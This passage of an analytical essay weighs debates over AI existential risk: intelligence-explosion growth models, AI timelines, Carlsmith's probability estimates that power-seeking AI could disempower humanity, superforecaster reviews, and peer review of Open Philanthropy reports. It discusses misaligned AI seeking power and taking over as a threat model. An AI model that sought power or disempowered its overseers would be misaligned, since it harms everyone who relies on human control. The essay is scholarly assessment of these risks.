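| 2.8 times as much | 0.67 | 1.4 times as long | 75 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. In the top row, the workforce doubles while the difficulty rises by only 40%, so a thousandfold improvement takes a little over three years. In the bottom row, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and the same improvement takes a lifetime. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and crops shows that β is above zero, but the question is whether it is above λ. He accepts that diminishing returns are not decisive, and told Sevilla that they were only one of five reasons for doubt.

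Measurements of *r* fall on both sides of the threshold for runaway growth. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answer the philosophical critics partly with empirical estimates. A reader of their draft noticed an error in one 90% interval they had quoted. The corrected interval runs from 0.82, at which growth would fizzle out, to 2.42, at which it would explode.

Much also depends on whether chips count as a separate input to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses figures based on an AI laboratory, with growth rates of about 1.1 for software efficiency, 0.85 for researchers and 1.3 for computing power. Dividing 1.1 by 0.85 gives an *r* of 1.3, which is enough for an explosion. But researchers need chips to run experiments, and if computing power accounts for two-thirds of the research input, *r* falls to just under 1. Adding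 AI researchers would then increase only the remaining third of the input, so the effective *r* would be about 0.3. On these assumptions, progress would peter out unless companies kept adding chips.

Another disagreement is about whether copies of an AI system would contribute as much to research as different people do. A critic of *Rebooting the singularity* objected that new human researchers bring different ideas and training, while copies of an AI system are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied that if a laboratory could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher, the copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring people must eventually settle for weaker candidates. The critic accepted that a few copies would help but expected diminishing returns from many, because a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots. No laboratory has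 yet run on copies for long enough to settle this dispute about λ.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, widen the model to include other kinds of research and the research funding that higher output provides. Growth becomes explosive if all these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere, they get a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. This answers the claim that any single bottleneck must stop an explosion, but the answer depends on an assumption about the speed of automation, which a sceptic can also question.

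In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) predict something between a fizzle and a very rapid, sustained explosion, and admit that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence their results. Both sides, then, accept that a software intelligence explosion is speculative, but they disagree about whether it deserves a substantial probability or a very small one.

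### Explosions without infinity

Ord, a philosopher, supports part of Thorstad's case by looking at how long each round of improvement takes. In the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord proves that when improvement comes in separate rounds, growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. For example, this cannot happen if each round takes at least a month, however large the improvements are.

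Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each loop of AI improvement. It takes seconds to redesign the software tools around a model, months to improve its initial training, and decades to replace the machines that make advanced chips. The quickest of these loops would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. He therefore expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

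This is less than Bostrom promised, but it should not reassure sceptics much. Ord notes that even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's progress. Thorstad's own bottleneck example, in which a tenth of the process can't be improved, allows exactly this tenfold increase. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson similarly defend a weak version of the singularity hypothesis, against which Thorstad's arguments are less effective. They consider it nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong version and much easier to support.

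The software models also have a gap, because they measure how much AI labour a given number of chips can supply, not how intelligent that labour is. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. A million tireless researchers of human ability could change the world very quickly, but it takes a further argument to show that they would produce anything as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

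### The timelines against events

In his 2021 review, Wallace gave a 10% probability to APS systems becoming possible and affordable by 2070. Aschenbrenner gave 25% and Garfinkel 30%. Thorstad gave 75%, higher than Carlsmith's own 65%, so someone can doubt runaway growth without expecting long timelines.

The long timelines now look too long. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* described the best systems as handling tasks of several hours and about to reach a full day. The best agents now often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more. METR has trouble measuring these agents because the longest tasks in its test take people 16 hours and, as Ord notes, METR says it cannot estimate anything beyond that. AI systems also write code for their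 successors and run experiments to improve them.

Whether these agents already count as APS systems depends on how much planning and strategic awareness the definition requires, which several reviewers found unclear in 2021. METR's figures don't settle this, because they cover a fairly narrow range of computer work. Ord points out that even an infinite score would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on tasks of that kind, and that it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. But even if these agents don't count, Wallace's estimate is now very hard to defend, because it implies a 90% chance that nobody will be able to build an APS system affordably in the next 44 years.

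Cotra's timeline was also too long. She and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold a year between 2020 and 2025. At that rate a millionfold increase takes less than six years, rather than the nearly eleven their forecast implied. They were close on spending and on the price of chips. Most of the error came from algorithms, whose efficiency about tripled each year, when they had assumed it would grow by 30%.

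Cotra had admitted spending less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it would be a harder and less well-defined target. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more of the easy gains remain. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version of the model, its estimate for human-level AI moved to about 2030. In Cotra's original model, a date that early had less than a 10% chance.

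Some critics had expected this. Yudkowsky distrusted Cotra's biological comparisons and argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. No wholly new method has been needed so far, but he was right that her dates were too late. Kokotajlo's median in his 2021 review was 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain quantities. A blogger called Nostalgebraist complained mainly that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law continuing, but a secondary criticism, that the figure for algorithms had little support, turned out to be more important.

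None of these critics was writing as an academic philosopher. The philosophers' published objections have mostly concerned Carlsmith's argument or the singularity hypothesis in general, and Thorstad's paper mentions Cotra's report only in passing. Her report was the part of the foundation's work most exposed to numerical error, yet it seems to have received little detailed attention from the philosophers who called its premises speculative. Cotra's premises were uncertain, as the philosophers said, but the uncertainty hid a mistake in the opposite direction from the one sceptics usually suspect.

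However, fast progress since 2020 does not show that growth will become explosive. Progress under Moore's law also looked effortless until economists counted the researchers behind it. Of the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute, a factor of 3.6 came from using more computation, and the better algorithms came from a growing research effort with more chips for experiments. Estimating *r* requires dividing progress by effort, so rapid progress with rapidly growing effort is compatible with *r* above or below 1.

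Even a good estimate of returns over some period would not settle whether an explosion will happen, because high returns may later fall and low returns may later rise. Thorstad faulted Chalmers for drawing a conclusion about the whole curve from one point on it, and Ord shows that everyone faces the same difficulty. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report how long each round of training takes. If those times stopped falling while AI did a growing share of the research, the most extreme forecasts would become much less likely.

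## Probabilities without an agreed basis

Researchers can check forecasts of AI progress against the new systems that companies train. They can't check the later premises of Carlsmith's argument this way, such as the claim that damage by misaligned AI would grow until it disempowered nearly everyone. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of 40%. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he explains that a trillion dollars of damage is very different from complete disempowerment, and that it is not "a foregone conclusion" that the first would lead to the second, especially if AI progresses slowly.

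This is a good reason not to say 99%, but it is hard to see why it favours 40% over 4%. Critics therefore charge that a report can give careful reasons for thinking a premise possible without justifying the particular probability it assigns. Using 4% for disempowerment lowers Carlsmith's total from about 5% to 0.5%, and using 4% for alignment difficulty as well lowers it to 0.05%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general version of the charge in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases. An AI takeover has no past cases and no accepted theory to support an estimate. Suggested comparisons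 with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents reveal little about losing control of a superintelligent machine. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They object only to governments relying on such numbers, not to academics producing them.

Past data do not guarantee agreement either. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 estimates of catastrophic risks. Two groups had used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues also explain that in most sciences, evidence eventually outweighs a researcher's starting beliefs, but this field has too little evidence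 for that. They still want numbers, because nobody can set priorities among risks without them, and they recommend more structured ways of collecting expert judgment.

### Why Thorstad rarely gives a number

Thorstad usually avoids publishing probabilities. He explained why in an online reply to Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who had criticised his work on the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad wrote that he gives no probability for the hypothesis because "I don't take myself to have given adequate grounds for a probability assignment". When he calls the arguments for a claim inconclusive, he wants readers to decide for themselves how badly the arguments fail and what probability results. He added that referees would make him remove such numbers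 anyway. He tries to be more precise when he writes for effective altruists, who often state their own probabilities.

He thinks his opponents assign probabilities too readily. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a blog post from December 2025, describes a common response to his criticisms. When he argues that a bold claim about the future is implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it, his opponent disputes neither point directly, but says that the claim deserves some nontrivial probability, perhaps 1%, and that this is enough because so much is at stake. In one of his examples, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a 0.01% chance to a future with 10⁵² happy people and concludes that we should expect 10⁴⁸ of them.

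Thorstad's first complaint is that anyone can invent an extreme scenario and argue from a small chance that it is true. Pascal argued that we should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs everything else. Critics answered that there might equally be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. The sensible response is to call this wildly improbable, not to look for an equally extreme scenario on the other side.

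Thorstad adds that most detailed claims about the far future must have very low probabilities, because there are countless alternatives and only one can be true. He would readily give the time of carols less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰. The time of perils is more plausible, but the strong version requires risk to be perhaps 10 to 20% this century, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stay low for a million years or more. He does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000.

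The strategy also becomes less effective with repetition. Relying on one claim with a probability of 1% reduces an argument's expected value by a factor of 100, and relying on a dozen independent claims of this kind reduces it by a factor of 10²⁴.

Thorstad makes the related complaint that effective altruists "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks", which he calls *regression to the inscrutable*. Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert, in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, asked whether this might be reasonable, since if we have studied asteroids and climate change and found that they are unlikely to wipe out humanity, any serious risk must come from something we understand less well.

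Thorstad agreed that if we knew existential risk was high, ruling out the familiar causes would be good evidence for the unfamiliar ones. But we don't know that, so ruling out causes should mainly lower our estimate of the total risk. Suppose ten possible causes of extinction this century each have a 1% chance of occurring, leaving a 90% chance of survival. If we then rule out nine, the probability of the last rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, while the total risk falls from 10% to about 1.1%.

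Thorstad goes further and says that we should lower our estimate for the remaining cause. This further assumes that the failure of earlier alarms is evidence about the next one. He supports this by citing early warnings about self-replicating nanotechnology that came to nothing. That is a reasonable point about the people giving the warnings, but the finding that volcanoes are unlikely to kill everyone is not in itself evidence about AI. Carlsmith reached his 5% by arguing for each premise rather than by elimination, so the complaint applies to his report only if those arguments are weak.

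### What a 1% chance can and can't do

Chappell's argument is about uncertainty between models. Suppose we are 99% confident in a model on which some project is worth 1, and give 1% to another on which it is worth 1,000,000. The expected value is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,001.

Nearly all of this comes from the model we think is probably wrong, so showing that the high-stakes model is unlikely doesn't justify treating the stakes as low. A sceptic has to show that the model is extremely unlikely, or that an equally likely possibility would cancel it out.

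This is correct, and people make the same mistake in ordinary life. Most houses never burn down, but refusing fire insurance for that reason would be foolish. The argument depends heavily on the 1% figure, though, as we can see by changing it.

| Probability of the model worth 1,000,000 | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 |
| 1 in a million | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 |

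We should take the top row seriously if the 1% comes from a long record of similar cases. If somebody chose 1% because it sounds modest, the result is as arbitrary as that choice. One commenter who debated this with Chappell imagined polling seven-year-olds on whether gravity weakens with the second, twentieth or two-hundredth power of distance. Even if we gave each wrong answer only about 3%, the average would be the ninth power, which is absurd, so a weight that looks cautious can still be far too large. Chappell replied that he reasons similarly about a stranger who promises astronomical rewards in exchange for your wallet, and gives the promise a lower probability the bigger it gets. But he finds the case for astronomical stakes in preventing extinction much more credible than the stranger's promise.

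In the comments under Thorstad's post, Chappell said that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had mainly been explaining how expected value works, not assigning probabilities without evidence, and that the 1% was only an illustration for readers with roughly similar starting beliefs. He also said that Thorstad's published paper called the case for the time of perils inconclusive, as though that were enough to dismiss it, but never argued that the probability was negligible.

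Chappell is mostly right about his own argument, which is conditional. If a high-stakes model deserves a probability of 1%, it dominates the expected value calculation. But he also wrote that the time of perils "can (and should)" shape our judgments of expected value. That assumes the time of perils deserves a non-negligible probability, and he gave no new argument for this. Thorstad made the misunderstanding more likely by not stating his own probability. A reader who learns only that the case is inconclusive cannot tell whether Thorstad's probability is 30% or one in 10¹⁰⁰, and Chappell's argument succeeds only against the first.

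Chappell has also argued that refusing to quantify a risk effectively gives it no weight. This is often true in practice, because leaving a risk out of a budget or cost-benefit analysis amounts to counting it as zero. But in the interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad mentions alternatives, such as using a range of probabilities or the scenario planning that governments and oil companies use to look fifty years ahead. A range does give the risk some weight, but it may not settle the decision. If the chance in the example above were between one in ten million and 1%, the expected value would be between 1.1 and about 10,001, and somebody would still have to choose a rule for acting on that range.

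They disagree most deeply about which priors to start from. When the interviewers asked what makes a claim extraordinary, Thorstad said he just meant implausible, and that at this stage "we're mostly back to priors". Chappell answers that sceptics are not entitled to treat their own priors as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions extremely implausible, including what he takes to be Thorstad's near-certainty that people will not settle other star systems within the next two thousand years. Each can reasonably ask the other for an argument, but claiming that the other side bears the burden of proof does not settle the dispute.

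The carols example does not settle this in Thorstad's favour. Most people want humanity to survive and will work for it, whereas hardly anyone would want a future of compulsory carols. Risk could also be high and then fall in many ways, but only a few bizarre series of events would make carols compulsory. So the time of perils deserves a much higher probability than the time of carols, but we can't tell from this comparison how much higher.

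Chappell's argument makes the choice between 40% and 4% less urgent for the power-seeking report. A total risk of 0.5% would still justify a lot of effort if the outcome is the permanent loss of humanity's future. But the argument can't be used to show that either number is right, or to defend an estimate against someone who thinks the total risk is one in several million.

### Does multiplying six numbers make the total too low?

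Other critics think Carlsmith's method made his estimate far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares accused him of the multi-stage fallacy, in which people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step of an argument about 50%. An argument with *n* steps then gets an overall probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

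The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so the mistake must lie in the probabilities themselves. Soares thinks people don't raise the probabilities of later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones happened. If the first two surprising steps of a prediction come true, whoever made it has probably understood something, and we should become much more confident in the rest. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who he thinks underestimated Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as a series of separate hurdles. A single cause, such as being an effective campaigner, could get a candidate over all of them.

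Soares also tested himself with quick answers to Carlsmith's six premises. They multiplied to 69%, compared with 77% for the three-premise version, and he took the difference as a sign that he was making the same mistake. Kokotajlo drew the same conclusion from his own answers. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland similarly complained that asking only how to avoid catastrophe pushes estimates down. He thought Carlsmith's report should also have asked how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

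Carlsmith answered that some predictions do consist of many separate claims. For example, the chance that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you is found by multiplying the probabilities of the separate events. The skill is to divide an argument where it naturally divides and to make any shared cause a separate premise. He thought that the case for AI catastrophe needs at least about three claims: that powerful AI arrives, that aligning it is hard, and that people fail and lose everything. Reasonable people can doubt each of these for different reasons. How hard alignment is, for example, has little to do with when AI arrives.

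He did concede to Soares that he was considering a higher figure for disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with complete disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed. But his numbers do not fit the pattern of 50% at every step. The six figures average about 64%, and the three in his shorter version average 40%. The shorter version gave nearly the same total because its figures were lower, though he doubted that this proved much.

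Soares also wanted Carlsmith to try calculating the chance of survival instead. Suppose that to survive, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether survival requires all three. A mediocre research community might manage an easy problem, and people might get lucky with less than twenty years.

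The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne also start from survival, but they treat the ways of surviving as alternatives. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us. People might ban the research, an outcome the philosophers call a "cultural plateau". Powerful systems might have goals that make them harmless. Or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the philosophers calculate the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

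For example, if each of the four routes has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 30% chance, it is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

The arithmetic here is much the same as in Carlsmith's method, because the failure of any of his premises would also prevent the catastrophe. Adding more routes to survival lowers the estimated chance of doom, just as adding more steps to a catastrophe does. But here people judge whether a rescue will work, rather than whether a catastrophe will get past its next stage. Somebody who hesitates to say that the catastrophe will probably advance may hesitate just as much to say that a rescue will probably work, and that caution about rescues raises the estimated chance of doom.

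The routes also affect one another. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, discuss Cappelen and colleagues' suggestion that preventing small accidents could make a ban less likely, because people would see less reason for one. They add that a ban could buy time for alignment research, or could stigmatise and halt it. Anyone who estimated the four chances separately and then multiplied them would miss these effects.

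The same worry applies to Thorstad's own method. For a book manuscript called *Beyond longtermism*, Thorstad is developing a strategy of "shedding zeroes". He accepts that some projects look many orders of magnitude better than others, then raises a series of objections that each remove a few zeroes. Five objections that each removed two zeroes would together remove ten, but several of them might depend on the same assumption, such as that bold claims about the future deserve very low priors. A reader who rejected this assumption would restore several sets of zeroes at once.

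### The superforecasters' estimates

People with a record of accurate predictions might estimate these probabilities better. Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 to have Carlsmith's report reviewed by superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. The company Good Judgment ran the project, and 21 superforecasters wrote reviews. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The forecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined in. They could revise their answers in a final round in May 2023. The published figures are the medians of everyone's last answers.

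| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall** | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought alignment would more likely than not be difficult, which is the premise that the philosophical argument about instrumental convergence mostly concerns. They were more optimistic overall because they expected people to prevent serious damage or at least stop it from spreading. The last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is largely an ethical matter, as Carlsmith points out, and skill at predicting events such as elections does not particularly qualify someone to judge it.

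The forecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. We would expect this if people underestimate the probability of long chains, which the survey had warned them about. But the product of several medians can differ from the median of several products, so the gap doesn't prove that the forecasters made this mistake. A few answers were also less exact than they looked. The original data recorded one forecaster as answering 0.01% to several questions, but Carlsmith thought the written review supported answers like "less than 0.5%".

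Carlsmith became only somewhat more sceptical of his own view, because the written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future. He admitted, however, that if higher estimates would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less so.

Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that forecasters' track records come from questions settled within six months to two years, and so are little evidence that they can predict much further ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher on one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion on another. A good record therefore can't show that somebody who says 1% is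 more reliable than somebody who says one in a million.

This matters less for the choice between 40% and 4%. Someone who gives each of twenty events a 40% chance expects about eight to happen, while someone who gives each a 4% chance expects about one, so ordinary questions would soon show who was right. It is harder to know whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to this one. Events can at least test the early premises. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance to artificial general intelligence by 2070, which already looks low given what AI agents can do. Their 5% for disempowerment is much harder to test, because it is conditional on damage that has not occurred.

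Discussion has not produced agreement either. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the institute reports that few participants changed their minds, although it paid participants for being persuasive. One participant later said that their group had hardly argued. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons, so general pessimism may explain part of the spread.

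The institute then brought committed sceptics and worriers together for a smaller project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither side moved much. The institute looked for questions whose answers would soon be known and might bring the sides closer. It expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one point.

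### What anchored one in 4.5 million?

Thorstad's answers to Open Philanthropy's questionnaire multiply to 0.00002%. Giving them did not break his own rule, because Open Philanthropy had asked for rough subjective probabilities and he was not writing for a journal. But a very low probability needs support just as a high one does. Thorstad accepts this, since he says readers would rightly object if he ended a paper by giving the time of perils hypothesis a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

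Thorstad's argument that rival stories about the far future exclude each other does not produce a probability as low as his 0.1% for Carlsmith's premise about alignment. Either it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in harmful ways, as the premise claims, or it won't. With only two possibilities, the mathematics does not require the first to be that unlikely.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with what he has said elsewhere. Pierson and Gibert reminded him that, when pressed on another podcast, he had put existential risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, which would be about one in 600. He also agreed with them that any substantial near-term risk must come from exotic sources that are difficult to evaluate, and AI is the most prominent of these. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because the questionnaire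 covered only misaligned AI and the years to 2070. But if both are right, this kind of AI risk makes up roughly one part in 7,500 of the total, and he has not said where the rest would come from.

Very low estimates also have an outsized effect in a chain of multiplied probabilities. A reader of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* suggested being more hesitant about them than about very high ones. If Thorstad's 98% for the final premise should have been 88%, his total would fall by a tenth. If his 0.1% for alignment difficulty should have been 10%, his total would rise a hundredfold.

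Chappell's point about models also applies here. Suppose Thorstad were 99% sure of his own reasoning and gave a 1% chance to Carlsmith's estimate being about right. His overall estimate would then be at least 1% of 5%, or 0.05%, which is more than 2,000 times the figure he reported. To keep his total at 0.00002%, he would have to give Carlsmith's estimate less than one chance in 230,000 of being about right. He could fairly ask where the 1% comes from, but Carlsmith's estimate is a serious one. Tarsney and Levinstein read the same report and reached totals close to his, and it would take remarkable confidence to give all three so little chance of being right.

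Thorstad could reply that he meant the number only as the product of six quick answers, not as a final judgment. In that case, we can infer that he thinks the risk is very low, but not that he puts it anywhere near one in 4.5 million. His academic papers don't provide a more considered estimate, because in them he deliberately leaves the probability to the reader.

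## Peer review, funding and independence

In June 2023, Thorstad argued in a series of blog posts about effective altruism that journals check research much better than Open Philanthropy does. Effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible, shaped much of the foundation's giving. Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers for rough probabilities instead of words like "plausible" or "unlikely", but Thorstad expects journal referees to object to such numbers.

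### What a journal can do that a commissioned reviewer can't

When a philosopher submits a paper to a good journal, the editors usually send it to at least two specialists. These referees advise the editors to accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes, and the paper may go through several rounds before the editors decide. The author doesn't learn who the referees are. In many fields the referees don't know who the author is either, so they can't favor an author for being famous.

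| | Journal review, as Thorstad describes it | Review of the power-seeking report |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | An independent scholarly publisher | The foundation that employed the author |
| Timing | Before publication | At least partly after a public draft of April 2021 |
| Choice of reviewers | Editors pick specialists, usually with doctorates and relevant publications | The foundation picked people from several fields, some because it expected them to disagree |
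| Anonymity | Authors don't know who the reviewers are | Ten of the twelve published reviews carry names |
| Power to demand changes | Editors can make changes a condition of acceptance | None |
| Power to reject | Editors decide, on the reviewers' advice | None |

Thorstad thinks lack of anonymity makes reviewers too kind. They may want to stay on good terms with the author and with a foundation that has paid them generously. If the reviews will be published, they also know that most readers will be committed effective altruists. His other main complaint is that reviewers can't block a report. He had never heard of Open Philanthropy scrapping one after bad reviews, though he allowed that it might have happened occasionally. In a later online comment, he said that some of the foundation's reviews had been unenthusiastic and that it hadn't always acted on them.

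The form for the power-seeking report let reviewers send private remarks to the foundation employee who organised the reviews. Reviewers could therefore keep a criticism from Carlsmith, but the foundation would still see it.

Garfinkel's review illustrates both complaints. He began by calling the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, then raised many pages of objections. He couldn't tell, for example, which outcomes would count as permanently disempowering humanity, and could see a case for either answer about a world run by computer emulations of human minds. He also suggested that the report should concentrate on single AI systems, because a large network of simpler systems might go wrong for different reasons and need different safeguards. Carlsmith called part of this "an important and useful point", but the foundation's reviewers couldn't require him to deal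 with it, whereas a journal editor could have refused to publish until he did.

### The evidence that peer review works

Part of Thorstad's evidence is a 2008 survey of researchers by Mark Ware, in which 93% disagreed that peer review is unnecessary and 83% believed that without it "there would be no control". 89% also said that review had improved their last published paper. Authors are in a good position to know whether a referee caught a mistake, but these authors were describing published papers, and the survey doesn't show what they would have said about their rejected ones.

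He also cites two studies that compare reviews with later results. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) found that, among projects the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2005, those with better review scores produced more publications and citations. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) found that the more strongly referees recommended papers submitted to four leading economics journals, the more citations those papers later received.

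Both studies measure how much other researchers used a piece of work, but researchers can cite a paper often because it is wrong in an interesting way. People in AI safety cited the foundation's reports widely, so the reports did well by this measure. Thorstad would be unlikely to accept that as a defence, because two months earlier he had warned that effective altruists might create a false sense of consensus by citing one another. But if citations can mislead in one field, they are imperfect evidence of quality in others too.

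The results are also better evidence about the judgment of specialists than about the other features of journal review. As Thorstad reports them, they don't compare anonymous referees with named ones, or referees who can block a paper with those who can't. They give a foundation good reason to choose reviewers with a strong record in the relevant field, but much less reason to let those reviewers block a report.

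Thorstad's examples of poor work also come from outside Open Philanthropy. He quotes critics of Conjecture, an AI safety company, who thought all its public research combined would not make an acceptable workshop paper. He doesn't point to a mistake in any of the foundation's reports that a referee would have caught.

Cotra's forecast contained a serious mistake in its figure for algorithmic progress, which Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn criticised in public. Their criticism shows the value of open discussion. But the episode also supports Thorstad's view, because nobody could make Cotra find better evidence for the figure before thousands of people relied on it. A journal's referees might or might not have spotted the mistake.

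### Reviews that anyone can read

Journals normally keep referees' reports confidential, so readers of a published article know that it passed review, but not how narrowly or what the referees disliked. By contrast, anyone can read what Levinstein and Wallace thought of each premise in Carlsmith's argument, as well as Carlsmith's replies to Soares.

Published reviews also let readers judge the reviewers. If Thorstad had been one of two anonymous referees for a journal, the editors might have rejected the report partly because of his 0.1% estimate for alignment difficulty, and nobody else could have examined that estimate. But publishing reviews can deter reviewers. The economist who declined to make a review public in the foundation's format would probably not have worried about sending a confidential report to an editor.

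Foundations could publish reviews from people who agree to sign them, and also ask an independent editor to collect anonymous ones. The editor couldn't stop a foundation from publishing its own report, but could publish a verdict on it.

### Delay, and the case for abolishing review before publication

Journals and academic presses publish slowly, which is a problem when the subject changes every few months. Shakked Noy, an economist who contributed to the 2025 book in which Carlsmith's argument appeared, says in the online *Summary thread* that he and his father wrote their chapter in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. He thinks the chapter has held up well, but a three-year delay doesn't suit readers who want an up-to-date account of AI.

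Peer review can also preserve faults. The paper by Southan, Ward and Semler on whether rational agents must preserve their goals has "timing problem" in its title. One of its authors explained online that, after the journal had asked for revisions, a supervisor's comments showed that timing wasn't the real issue. The comments led to a better argument, but the paper kept its misleading title because a new one might have made the journal treat the revision as a different paper.

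Heesen and Bright (2020), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, argue that journals should abolish pre-publication review. Researchers would post their papers online, as many physicists already do, and other specialists would assess them afterwards. Where Heesen and Bright think the evidence allows a reasonably confident answer, they find that abolition would have good or neutral effects on scientists' incentives and behaviour. They conclude that it "weakly dominates" the present system, meaning that it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. They also argue that peer review takes enormous time and resources, while research has so far failed to confirm the specific benefits claimed for it.

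*Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022) raises three objections. Changing the system would itself take resources. Review before publication may protect papers from some kinds of bias. Without it, researchers would face many more papers, which could make good ones harder to find. Aczel et al. (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, conclude that a fair assessment would need much better data on how the system works.

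Thorstad points out that critics of peer review nearly always publish in peer-reviewed journals, as Heesen and Bright did. This is a weak objection to their view, since academics need such publications to get jobs even if they dislike the system. The more serious difficulty for the foundation is that Heesen and Bright's proposal relies on specialists reading and criticising work after it appears. Thorstad says that most scholars expect writing by effective altruists to be poor and therefore don't read it. He offers no survey to support this, but if he is right, the foundation's reports may not be reviewed by the best-qualified people either before or after publication.

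### An editor who would not publish the criticism

Thorstad's own experience with journals complicates his advice. He reports that *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, which had published Heesen and Bright, rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems. According to Thorstad, the editor found the arguments he was criticising "all over the place", from "silly napkin-math" to speculative metaphysics and formal work on reinforcement learning. The editor thought the people making these arguments wanted to look like scientists, and worried that publishing "a critical takedown of these arguments could lend legitimacy to that appearance".

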